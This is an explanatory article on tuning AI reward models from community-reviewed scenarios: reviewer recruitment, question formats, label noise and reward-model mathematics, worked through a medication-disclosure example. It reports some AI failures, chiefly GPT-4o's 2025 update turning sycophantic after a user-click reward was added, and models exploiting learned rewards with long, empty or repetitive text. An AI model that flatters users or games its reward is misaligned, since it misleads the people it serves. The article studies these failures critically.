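# Tuning AI reward functions on community-reviewed scenarios: label quality, manipulation and drift

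## What is tuned, and how reviewers' judgements reach the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting an AI system according to people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. After initial training on internet text, they reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Changing this requires a way to measure how good an answer is, but for many of the questions people ask chatbots, nobody can write a formula for that. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and train the language model to produce answers that score well.

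The judgements can come from a wide community as well as from people the developer hires. A *reviewed scenario* is a described situation, with one or more possible AI responses, that members of a group have judged. Anyone who supplies a judgement is a *reviewer*. Each recorded judgement is a *label*, which can be a choice between two responses, a ranking, a rating or a vote.

For example, a user might tell a chatbot that a friend has stopped taking medication and ask whether to tell the friend's family. Answer A advises talking to the friend first. Answer B advises telling the family now. Suppose 55% of honest reviewers prefer A and 45% prefer B. Neither group has necessarily misread anything, because one reasonable person can give priority to the friend's privacy and another to the danger of delay.

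### From a label to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard process into four steps. First, reviewers rank possible outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to build a model that can score any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

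Reviewers label answers on a screen that shows the user's message and two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) describes several versions of this screen. Some offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties, but reduced each rating to which answer was preferred before training. Slight and strong preferences for the same answer were therefore recorded identically. Other designs get more information from each prompt a reviewer reads. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reviewers picked the best of four answers, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reviewers ranked four to nine answers, and a full ranking of nine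 gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The label "A over B" next enters the training data of a *reward model*: a model trained on labels to give any response a score. Developers usually build it from a language model, by attaching a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength and assumes that people choose an item with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If the strengths are e^rA and e^rB, where rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, then

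P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding five points to both answers changes nothing, so a score has no meaning apart from the scores of rival answers. For the medication scenario, solving the formula for the difference gives

rA − rB = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

That is a small gap. A 73/27 split corresponds to a gap of about 1, and a 90/10 split to about 2.2.

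Training finds the gap by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. For one label the loss is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one. Each label pushes the gap in its own direction, with a force equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice. Once the gap stands at 0.20, a label for A pushes it up with a force of 0.45 and a label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.55. Among a hundred labels the pushes cancel, because 55 × 0.45 equals 45 × 0.55, and the gap stays where it is. (If the developer first boils the hundred labels down to a single majority verdict for A, nothing pushes back, and the gap keeps growing for as long as training lasts.)

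In practice the balance is rougher. A single scenario seldom has a hundred labels, and the reward model scores all scenarios with the same parameters, so labels on quite different situations also move the gap. Developers also keep the training short. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley-Terry reward model for one pass through the data, because such models tend to overfit (memorise their examples) on a second.

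A gap of 0.20 also doesn't show why reviewers split. The Bradley-Terry model treats choices as noisy readings of a single underlying strength for each answer, so it gives the same 0.20 whether the public is almost indifferent, is divided into two camps with firm and opposed convictions, or mostly favours A but labels carelessly. How much this matters depends on the role the developer gives reviewers, and Coyne distinguishes three. Reviewers may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In that role, if the designers would choose A, the 45% are mistaken. Reviewers may instead supply evidence, and if the developer wants to estimate community opinion, the 45% is part of the finding. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of a population, in which case their labels resemble votes and the developer owes the losing side a fair procedure.

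### From the score to the model's behaviour

The *trained model* is the AI system whose behaviour developers adjust to score higher on the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. At this stage, the reward model scores new text that no person has judged, such as an answer about a neighbour who has stopped taking insulin, by generalising from the reviewed scenarios. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labels.

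The reward model is a stand-in for reviewers' opinions, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything the reviewers saw. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such text. Lambert gives two examples: long, confident-sounding responses that help nobody, and rare word fragments repeated because an accident of training gave them a high score. *Over-optimisation* means training so hard on a learned reward that its score rises while the quality it stood for falls. The usual defence is a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Training then maximises

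average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over texts the trained model produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text has become than it was at the start. The penalty is therefore heavy when the trained model favours text that the starting model would almost never have written. It appears already in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and most RLHF systems in 2026 still use a version of it.

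To see what β does in the medication scenario, suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and never gives any other. Training to the exact optimum multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(0.20/β). With β = 1, the trained model gives A 55% of the time, which happens to match the reviewers' split. With β = 0.1, it gives A 88% of the time. With β = 0.01, it gives B about once in 500 million replies. A slim majority among reviewers can thus become a near-certainty in the model, even though every label was sound and no reviewer asked for that. Values this low are used in practice. *RLBFF* tried 0.01 and 0.05 when training the language model and found 0.01 better. The comparison is loose, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between systems, and a real training run may not reach the optimum.

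### The layer above the reward

Large developers rarely rely on one reward model alone. They write rules about what it should favour, or mix its score with others. *Meta-layer* is a convenient name for anything above the reward model that decides what is scored or how scores count, but "meta" has no settled technical meaning in this field. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses "meta-reward model" for a component that rewrites the reward model's instructions during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), "meta-questions" are questions about a model's answer, and the reward comes from the same model's or another model's responses to them. In the broad sense, the meta-layer takes four forms.

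A written rule set states the behaviour the developer wants. OpenAI's rule set is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec combines hard rules that no user can override with defaults that users can change, and adds example answers on either side of difficult boundaries. A rule for the medication scenario could tell the model to suggest talking to the friend first unless delay would put someone in danger. This rule handles the disagreement by stating a condition, which a score gap of 0.20 cannot express.

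A *rubric* is narrower and consists of explicit, weighted criteria for scoring a response. One template that Lambert reproduces, for science questions, specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A rubric for the medication scenario might award five points for naming signs of an emergency and three for suggesting a talk with the friend, and subtract two for guessing at a diagnosis. Whoever writes the rubric chooses the figure of three, because a 55/45 split does not determine it.

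A judge model is a language model that applies the rules or the rubric and returns a verdict. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers alongside a written principle and picks the better one, and these choices replace human labels. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgement less than a cent. He also describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as less noisy but more biased, so collecting more AI labels does little to reduce their errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* acknowledges in its impact statement that rewards drawn from model judgements can entrench prevailing norms and favour persuasiveness over truth.

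The last form is the weights between several rewards, which are easy to overlook because they are only numbers. OpenAI trains on a mixture of signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, alongside other changes. The updated model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This did not require relabelling any answers. In the medication scenario, a user already set on phoning the family would probably click thumbs-up on answer B, whatever a wider group of reviewers had said.

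### The direct and the indirect route

Labels can reach the trained model directly, by training the reward model, with each label shifting the scores a little. They can also reach it indirectly, by leading to a change in a rule or rubric that then shapes the reward, typically through a judge model.

The direct route preserves small differences of opinion, at least as far as the reward model, but doesn't record the reasons for them. A developer can see that A outscores B by 0.20 but cannot look up why. The indirect route produces text that outsiders can read and dispute, but someone has to interpret the reviewers' judgements before they reach the model. If reviewers split 55/45 in favour of answer A, the people who maintain a rule set might write A into it, add an exception for emergencies, or leave the text alone, and the labels don't show which is right. According to OpenAI, public feedback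 has led to many changes in the Model Spec since its first version in 2024, but staff from across the company approve the final text. Anthropic has experimented with principles that outside groups wrote, and the CoVal project turns the judgements of a crowd into rubrics.

Revising a rule does not guarantee that the model's behaviour will change. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: training lags behind changes to the text, training sometimes accidentally teaches the opposite, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers in other situations.

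### Who the reviewers are

Volunteers are the most visible group of reviewers, but their judgements probably have the least direct effect on the reward. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, compare two models' answers and can declare a tie. Developers use the results mainly to rank models. Other volunteers comment on published rule sets, which is an indirect way to influence the reward.

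Paid contractors do much of the labelling that feeds training directly. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and he treats a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as a small one. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review.

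Researchers recruit survey panels to reflect a population. These panels come closest to meeting Coyne's requirements for authority, which are a random or representative group and a developer that has agreed to be bound by it. Their known influence has been mostly through written rules, as in OpenAI's 2025 public-input study, where the company kept the final decision.

Ordinary users supply labels while using a model, by clicking a thumb or choosing between two replies. Some companies use these clicks only to compare models, while others train on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, believed the April 2025 update was the first time OpenAI had used thumbs data as an additional reward. He called the practice risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

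This evidence suggests that the reviewers with the best claim to speak for a community influence the reward least directly. The evidence is thin, though, because companies publish little about their labelling. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both the full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### The steps and their typical failures

1. Choosing the scenarios, the reviewers and the question: the sample misses people with a stake in the answer, such as patients who have stopped a medication themselves, or the wording tilts reviewers towards one side.
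2. Checking the labels: hurried or careless clicks pass for real disagreement.
3. Combining the labels: a majority rule turns 55% into everyone.
4. Tuning the reward, the rubric or the rule: the reward model latches on to a surface feature of the preferred answers, such as their length, or a rule's author reads more into the labels than they contain.
5. Keeping out manipulation: an organised group submits labels to push the model its way. With 55 labels for A and 45 for B, eleven extra labels for B reverse the order.
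6. Training, and repeating the cycle: over-optimisation sets in, or behaviour drifts over several rounds in a direction that nobody chose.
7. Deciding on release: the tests do not measure the behaviour that changed. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

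## Choosing the scenarios, the reviewers and the question

The 55/45 split in the medication scenario depends partly on the developer, who chose the situation, the possible answers, the reviewers and the wording of the question. A different choice on any of these could shift the split even if no reviewer changed their mind.

### Scenarios and candidate answers

One way to find scenarios is to let reviewers write them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold live conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose. They asked each person for two conversations on anything at all, two on something personally important and two on something that people in their community disagree about. The instructions had a large effect on the topics people chose. When invited to be controversial, people raised abortion, gender identity and the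 Israel–Palestine conflict, but without guidance they tended to ask about recipes, travel and popular culture. Because reviewers choose their own topics, they seldom judge the same text. Kirk and colleagues accept that this freedom complicates controlled experiments and weakens the statistics. For example, if only one reviewer in a hundred brought up a friend's medication, nobody would learn that reviewers disagree about it.

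A fixed set of scenarios makes it possible to compare reviewers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took gender-related prompts from existing test sets and had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to them. Everyone's items came from the same pool of 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs, so differences between groups were unlikely to come from differences in topic. The drawback is that the researchers decide in advance which subjects are worth asking about.

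The candidate answers also restrict reviewers, though less visibly. A reviewer who favours answer B cannot choose it if both answers on the screen are versions of A. Developers usually produce candidates by running a language model several times with some randomness in its choice of words, controlled by a setting called temperature. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives people a real choice. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four answers. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus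 secular values, and "survival" values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

People's choices varied widely on both dimensions in every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and the English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human scores fell within the models' range. The human scores exclude every case in which someone chose the Llama reply, so they don't show how many people the default would have satisfied. When a model independently generated four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since it varies the words more than the values.

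The researchers got better results by simply asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test whether the difference carries through to training, the researchers built three versions of a dataset from PRISM's prompts. The candidate answers came from one model sampled independently, from PRISM's original 21 models, or from one model writing its answers together. A judge model picked whichever answer better fitted a given value, and the researchers trained language models on those picks. With independently sampled candidates, the trained models' answers beat the original model's only about half the time, as chance would predict, because a model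 can't learn a preference for answers that the data hardly contain. With jointly written candidates, they won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, and this stage used no human preferences, so the size of the gain for real reviewers is uncertain. But the comparison between the three datasets is fair, because the judge was the same for all of them.

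A cautious chatbot asked about the medication scenario might well produce four versions of "talk to your friend first". Reviewers who favour telling the family could then choose only by tone, and their labels would train the reward model on tone. The problem would not be visible in the labels, so someone has to read the candidate responses before collection starts and check whether any reasonable position is missing.

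Zhang and colleagues used this method for *Community Alignment*, the preference dataset that Meta released with the paper. In the first turn of each conversation, reviewers chose among three jointly written answers and a default Llama reply. Reviewers wrote some of the prompts, and others were fixed so that many people judged the same case.

### Recruiting reviewers

Open volunteering is the cheapest way to find reviewers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes an early project in which volunteers wrote and rated chatbot conversations for a public dataset. The organisers surveyed contributors through the project's channel on Discord, an online chat service, and received 270 replies. Respondents were predominantly male but varied widely in education, motives and knowledge of AI. About 40% had never contributed to an open-source project, and over 95% were glad to have taken part. The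 organisers note that the survey favoured people who were active on Discord at the time, so it mainly covered the keenest members of a group that had already selected itself. Open volunteering attracts many enthusiastic reviewers, but it misses people who haven't heard of the project or don't have time for it.

Paying people brings in reviewers who would never volunteer. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, which keeps a register of people willing to take part in paid studies. They matched their UK and US samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, so that places with many Prolific members would not dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

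Quotas correct a panel's makeup only on the characteristics they cover. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a study of how public opinion and expert knowledge could jointly guide language models, set quotas on Prolific for gender, age and political party. The panel resembled US adults fairly well on those characteristics. But Hispanic people made up 6% of the panel and 19% of the population, and people who had left education by middle school made up 1% of the panel and 10% of the population. Panel members were also more optimistic about AI than the public. Quotas like these also don't cover whether someone has stopped a medication or looked after someone who did.

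To measure how much the choice of reviewers can matter, Kirk and colleagues drew groups of 10 to 100 people from their UK and US samples, let each group pick its favourite language model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US, all-male groups made worse choices for the whole population than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white people did slightly better than representative groups for the whole population on average, but worse for people who were not white. Even the best-liked model in the US sample came top in only 45% of the comparisons that included it.

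Balancing the groups doesn't capture all the disagreement, because people within a group differ too. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. But agreement on toxicity within each group was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One or two people from each group would therefore not reliably represent the group's views.

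Community Alignment needed many more labels than PRISM, and Meta hired its reviewers through a data-labelling platform.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per reviewer | 6 | 26 |
| Reviewers per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90, by country and education |

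For a contested scenario, the most useful gain is that several reviewers judge the same prompt, because a single reviewer per prompt can't show a 55/45 split. However, the dataset covers only five countries, and only a subset of 2,215 reviewers is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Unlike the YouGov survey's sample, that subset does not match the population on education or region.

Existing online communities have experience of settling disagreements together, which volunteers and panels lack. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, argue for working with groups that share an identity and norms, such as Wikipedia's editors or a Reddit forum. This excludes ChatGPT's users and most paid crowdworkers. Community members know the setting in which an AI system would operate. Their rules and wikis record how opinion has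 changed, and they have ways of reaching decisions that people can accept.

The paper gives a hypothetical example close to the medication scenario. Members of a mental health forum cannot agree on which topics are harmful, so a list of banned topics doesn't work. After discussion, they agree to put warning labels on posts about past struggles and to immediately remove posts that encourage harmful behaviour. A poll on banned topics would not have produced that rule. However, Zent and colleagues report no experiment showing that labels from communities train better models.

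Zent and colleagues also acknowledge that discussion can amplify organisers and frequent posters at the expense of lurkers, who read without writing, and members on the fringe. An open process invites bad actors. Some communities have banned surveys after too many requests from researchers, and Zent and colleagues insist that a community must be free to refuse. There is also a limit to what one community can decide, since a patients' forum and a carers' forum could each discuss the medication scenario carefully and reach opposite answers.

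The right source therefore depends on how widely the result will apply. For a default that will apply to every user, the best starting point is a representative panel with extra places for people who have first-hand knowledge of the situation. A rule for one forum's assistant is better left to that forum's members. Volunteers are valuable for finding scenarios the developer overlooked, but how they divide on a question is weak evidence of how other people would.

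### Choosing a question format

Each format captures a different part of what a reviewer thinks about the friend's medication.

| Format | Example of a label | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A over B | Which answer the reviewer prefers | Strength and reasons are lost |
| Ranking | A, then a compromise, then B | Order among several answers | More reading; the gaps stay unknown |
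| Rating | A 70, B 60 | Strength, and whether both answers are poor | People use scales differently |
| Criterion rating | A: respects privacy 5, protects health 2 | Which qualities the reviewer sees in each answer | The developer picks the criteria |
| Free text | "Tell them only if he is in danger" | Reasons and conditions | Time, and someone must interpret it |

PRISM's reviewers rated answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their earlier numbers. Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings because a developer can convert them into a ranking later, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that sliders demand more thought, that each person uses them less consistently, and that one person's 60 may be another's 80.

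Ali and colleagues tested how much a finer rating scale helps. They collected five-point ratings, then made a three-point version by merging categories and a two-point version that also dropped the neutral answers. Models trained on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than those trained on the two-point ratings. Because every reviewer had used the five-point scale, the experiment measures the effect of simplifying ratings after they are collected. It doesn't show whether people would have answered a yes-or-no question more carefully.

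Rating answers on separate criteria shows mixed reactions that a single overall score would hide. Participants in that study also rated 21% of the answers they found emotionally aware as toxic. The timing of the questions matters too. Kirk and colleagues asked people which qualities they valued in an AI system before they used one, and later asked why they had chosen particular answers. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related. It is therefore safer to have reviewers apply criteria to an answer in front of them, as in OpenAI's CoVal project, where people rated criteria from −10 to 10 just after ranking answers to the same prompt.

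Only free text lets a reviewer raise a point that the developer hadn't thought of. PRISM's comments averaged 29 words, but each covered a whole conversation. Community Alignment has written reasons for 44% of individual comparisons, which ties each reason to a label. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) replaced the comment box with a conversation. A participant first criticised several examples of an agent's behaviour, explaining for instance why one was disrespectful. A language model then suggested which features seemed to drive these criticisms and which others the participant might consider, and the participant responded. A language model then used the whole conversation to judge new cases on the participant's behalf.

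On cases that participants had labelled themselves, the judge was 9 to 12% more accurate than a similar system without the reflective conversation. The evidence is slight, as it comes from 30 people aged 18 to 39, all recruited at one university, who judged a toy apple-picking game or self-driving car dilemmas. Participants also labelled the test cases after the conversation, so if the language model had influenced someone's views, that would have looked like a better understanding of them.

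### Data collection in OpenAI's 2025 study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that combined several of these formats. The company recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the US, and the others lived in Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their comments in their own language. The English requirement excludes many people in countries where fluency goes with schooling and income, and it probably made participants from different countries more alike than the general populations of those countries are.

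OpenAI showed participants synthetic prompts on matters where the ideal reply is a question of opinion, rather than asking them to read the Model Spec. Each prompt came with four responses. OpenAI generated three to cover different realistic views of how best to answer and took the fourth from GPT-4o, much as Meta combined deliberately varied answers with a default.

Each participant worked through between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked the four responses, explained the ranking, scored a set of ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI later used this data to draft changes to the Model Spec. At that rate, a thousand people supply between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings, which is fewer than Community Alignment collected, but each ranking comes with far more information.

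OpenAI admits that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, that the group was small relative to the world's population and that requiring English introduced selection bias. The most serious limit is in the question itself, because OpenAI asked participants to judge each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another or considering wider social effects. Someone could approve of a chatbot writing erotica, for example, without thinking about children's safety or users becoming emotionally dependent. A reply that seems harmless in one political conversation may seem less so when used to persuade millions. OpenAI's staff considered such effects in their own review, so the public's answers could not settle them.

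The medication scenario has the same gap. A reviewer who pictures one friend in trouble may sensibly choose to tell the family now. But a chatbot gives its advice to everyone who asks. If people expected their friends to tell their parents about a lapse, some would stop confiding, and their friends would have no chance to help. Reviewers can weigh that only if the question mentions it. OpenAI concludes that better methods would give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

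### When reviewers have no opinion

All of these designs assume that reviewers have an opinion to report. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on a question but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

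Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data for AI have the same problem. They distinguish non-attitudes from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference carries some information about a person's values, but it may change the next time they are asked. For Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, genuine preferences are what remains after excluding both of these and measurement artefacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task.

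The main test is whether a reviewer answers consistently, as someone with a settled view should. A developer can check this by asking the same question again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, or comparing the reviewer's answers to different questions about the same value. These checks don't detect differences in how reviewers understand the question. If one reviewer consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will pass, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of values.

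Few preference datasets include repeat answers from the same person to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow a partial test of consistency, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. When one person had scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PluriHarms reviewer gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

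The researchers then examined 44 inconsistencies in PRISM where the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In the clearest case, a reviewer saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same polite greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so 25 out of 44 is the share of non-attitudes among inconsistent cases, not among labels in general. The researchers assigned the categories by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. PRISM's hidden-number slider must also account for some of the inconsistency. All the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, while those on value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. For a question like the medication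 scenario, the more likely problem is therefore a real opinion that depends on the wording.

Either kind of instability can mislead. Suppose 100 reviewers split 55/45 in favor of answer A, but 30 of them have no view. If those 30 choose at random, about 15 land on each side. The other 70 then divide 40 to 30, which is 57% for A, so the recorded split is close to the real one. But if the screen always shows A first and those 30 pick whichever answer comes first, only 25 of the 70 people with an opinion prefer A and 45 prefer B, so the recorded majority is the reverse of the real one.

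In the PluriHarms data, such errors do not always seem to cancel out. The less consistent half of the reviewers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent reviewers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Reviewers' age, politics and other measured traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it at recruitment. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these reviewers would produce a better reward model.

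They propose a remedy for each category. Developers should drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, fix the task where it causes artefacts, and use methods that can represent genuine disagreement. To keep costs down, they suggest repeating a small set of questions. They cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option changed the results dramatically.

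Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the argument that statisticians already know how to model noisy reviewers. They agree that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on, but they object to treating that person like someone who has no preference or whose choice depends on the order of the options on the screen. They also reject careless clicking as a full explanation, since the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

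### Rewriting the medication question

A hurried developer might put the running scenario to reviewers like this:

> A friend has stopped taking medication. Which answer is better? A: Talk to your friend first. B: Tell the family now.

Reviewers have to invent most of the facts. The medication could be hay fever tablets or insulin, and the friend could have loving parents or a family they have good reason to avoid. Two reviewers who would agree on any fully described case can disagree here because they imagined different facts. "Better" is also vague, since it could mean better for the friend, for the user or as a general policy. Reviewers also have to pick a side even if they have no view.

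A stronger version supplies the facts and widens the choice:

> A user writes: "My friend is 34 and has bipolar disorder. He told me in confidence that he stopped his medication three weeks ago because of side effects. He is sleeping normally and going to work. His parents live nearby and he gets on well with them. Should I tell them?"
>
> The chatbot will give similar advice to everyone in this position. Rank these replies, or choose "I have no view".
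>
> A: Talk to your friend first, and offer to go with him to his doctor.
>
> B: Tell his parents now, and let him know you are doing it.
>
> C: Agree a date by which he will call his doctor, and tell his parents if he doesn't.
>
> D: Here are the signs that he is in danger. Whether to tell his parents is your decision.
>
> Which fact, if different, would change your first choice?

The sentence about everyone in this position prompts reviewers to think about social effects, which OpenAI's participants did not consider in their judgments. Replies C and D give people with intermediate views an option that fits, although they can also take more support from A than from B, or the reverse. The last question collects conditions that could go into a rule. Developers should shuffle the replies for each reviewer and show some reviewers a reworded version a few weeks later. The panel should also include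 people who have stopped a medication themselves and people who have cared for someone who did.

The better question takes longer to answer, and its result applies to fewer cases. A verdict about a calm man with bipolar disorder does not carry over to a friend who has stopped taking insulin, or to the same man after four nights without sleep. The developer can find out which facts change reviewers' answers by changing one at a time and asking again. If nearly everyone switches to B once the man stops sleeping, reviewers on both sides already agree about emergencies. If the calm version still divides them 55 to 45 between A and B, and they give the same answers when asked again, the developer has good reason to treat the split as a real difference of values.

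## Checking whether the labels can be trusted

Suppose reviewers split 55/45 on the rewritten medication question. Some chose B because they would tell the family. Others may have chosen it because they were tired, misread a reply or clicked on the wrong side of the screen. *Label noise* means labels that differ from what the reviewer would say on careful reflection. Real disagreement would remain even if everyone read carefully. A developer wants to remove the noise and keep the disagreement, but can't tell them apart from the labels alone.

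### What random errors do to the score

Suppose every reviewer has a one in five chance of recording the opposite of what they think. A then collects 80% of the labels from people who favour it and 20% of the labels from people who favour B:

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53.

The split becomes 53/47, and the score gap in the reward model falls from about 0.20 to ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12. For any flip rate f,

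recorded share = 1/2 + (1 − 2f) × (true share − 1/2).

At a flip rate f of 20%, the multiplier (1 − 2f) is 0.6, so A's ten-point lead shrinks to six points, and at 50% it disappears.

Below that rate, random flips don't change which answer is ahead on average, but they shrink its lead, and a smaller lead takes more labels to detect. To get a result two standard errors from a tie, a developer needs about 400 labels for a 55/45 split and about 1,100 for 53/47.

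Clear cases lose even more of their gap. A 90/10 split becomes 74/26, which cuts the gap from 2.2 to 1.05. A unanimous verdict becomes 80/20, so no gap can exceed 1.39. The reward model then distinguishes less reliably between an emergency, where everyone agrees, and a question where most people lean one way.

### Repeat questions and control questions

On a contested question, you can't learn much about how noisy the labels are by comparing different reviewers. If reviewers are split 55/45 and nobody makes a mistake, two chosen at random agree 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. If everyone flips a fifth of their labels by mistake, they still agree 50.2% of the time.

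Asking the same person a question twice is far more informative. A reviewer who flips one label in five gives matching answers when both labels are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The developer can work backwards from that match rate to a multiplier of √(2 × 0.68 − 1) = 0.6, and therefore a flip rate of 20%. A's recorded share is three points above half, and dividing by 0.6 gives five points, which restores the original 55/45 split.

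The estimate is rough unless there are many repeats. With 100 repeats, a true match rate of 68% could easily be measured as anything from 59% to 77%, which corresponds to flip rates from 29% down to 13%. The calculation also assumes that slips are independent. People who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, and someone who always clicks on the left-hand reply looks perfectly consistent. Delaying the repeat and reversing the order of the replies reduces both problems. If a reviewer's answer changes on the repeat, the label is unstable, but the reviewer may have been careless or may never have had a view.

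A *control question* is one that the developer already knows the answer to and mixes in with the ordinary questions without telling reviewers. In a control version of the medication scenario, the friend has swallowed the whole packet and won't wake up. One reply says to call an ambulance, and the other suggests talking at the weekend.

Suppose reviewers answer ten two-way controls and need eight right to pass. About 99% of reviewers who are right 95% of the time will pass, as will about 5% of those who click at random. But 68% of those who are right only 80% of the time will also pass, so ten controls can remove most of the people who aren't reading but will miss most of the moderately careless ones. The contested version of the scenario is unsuitable as a control, because everyone who sincerely prefers B would fail it.

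### Agreement beyond chance

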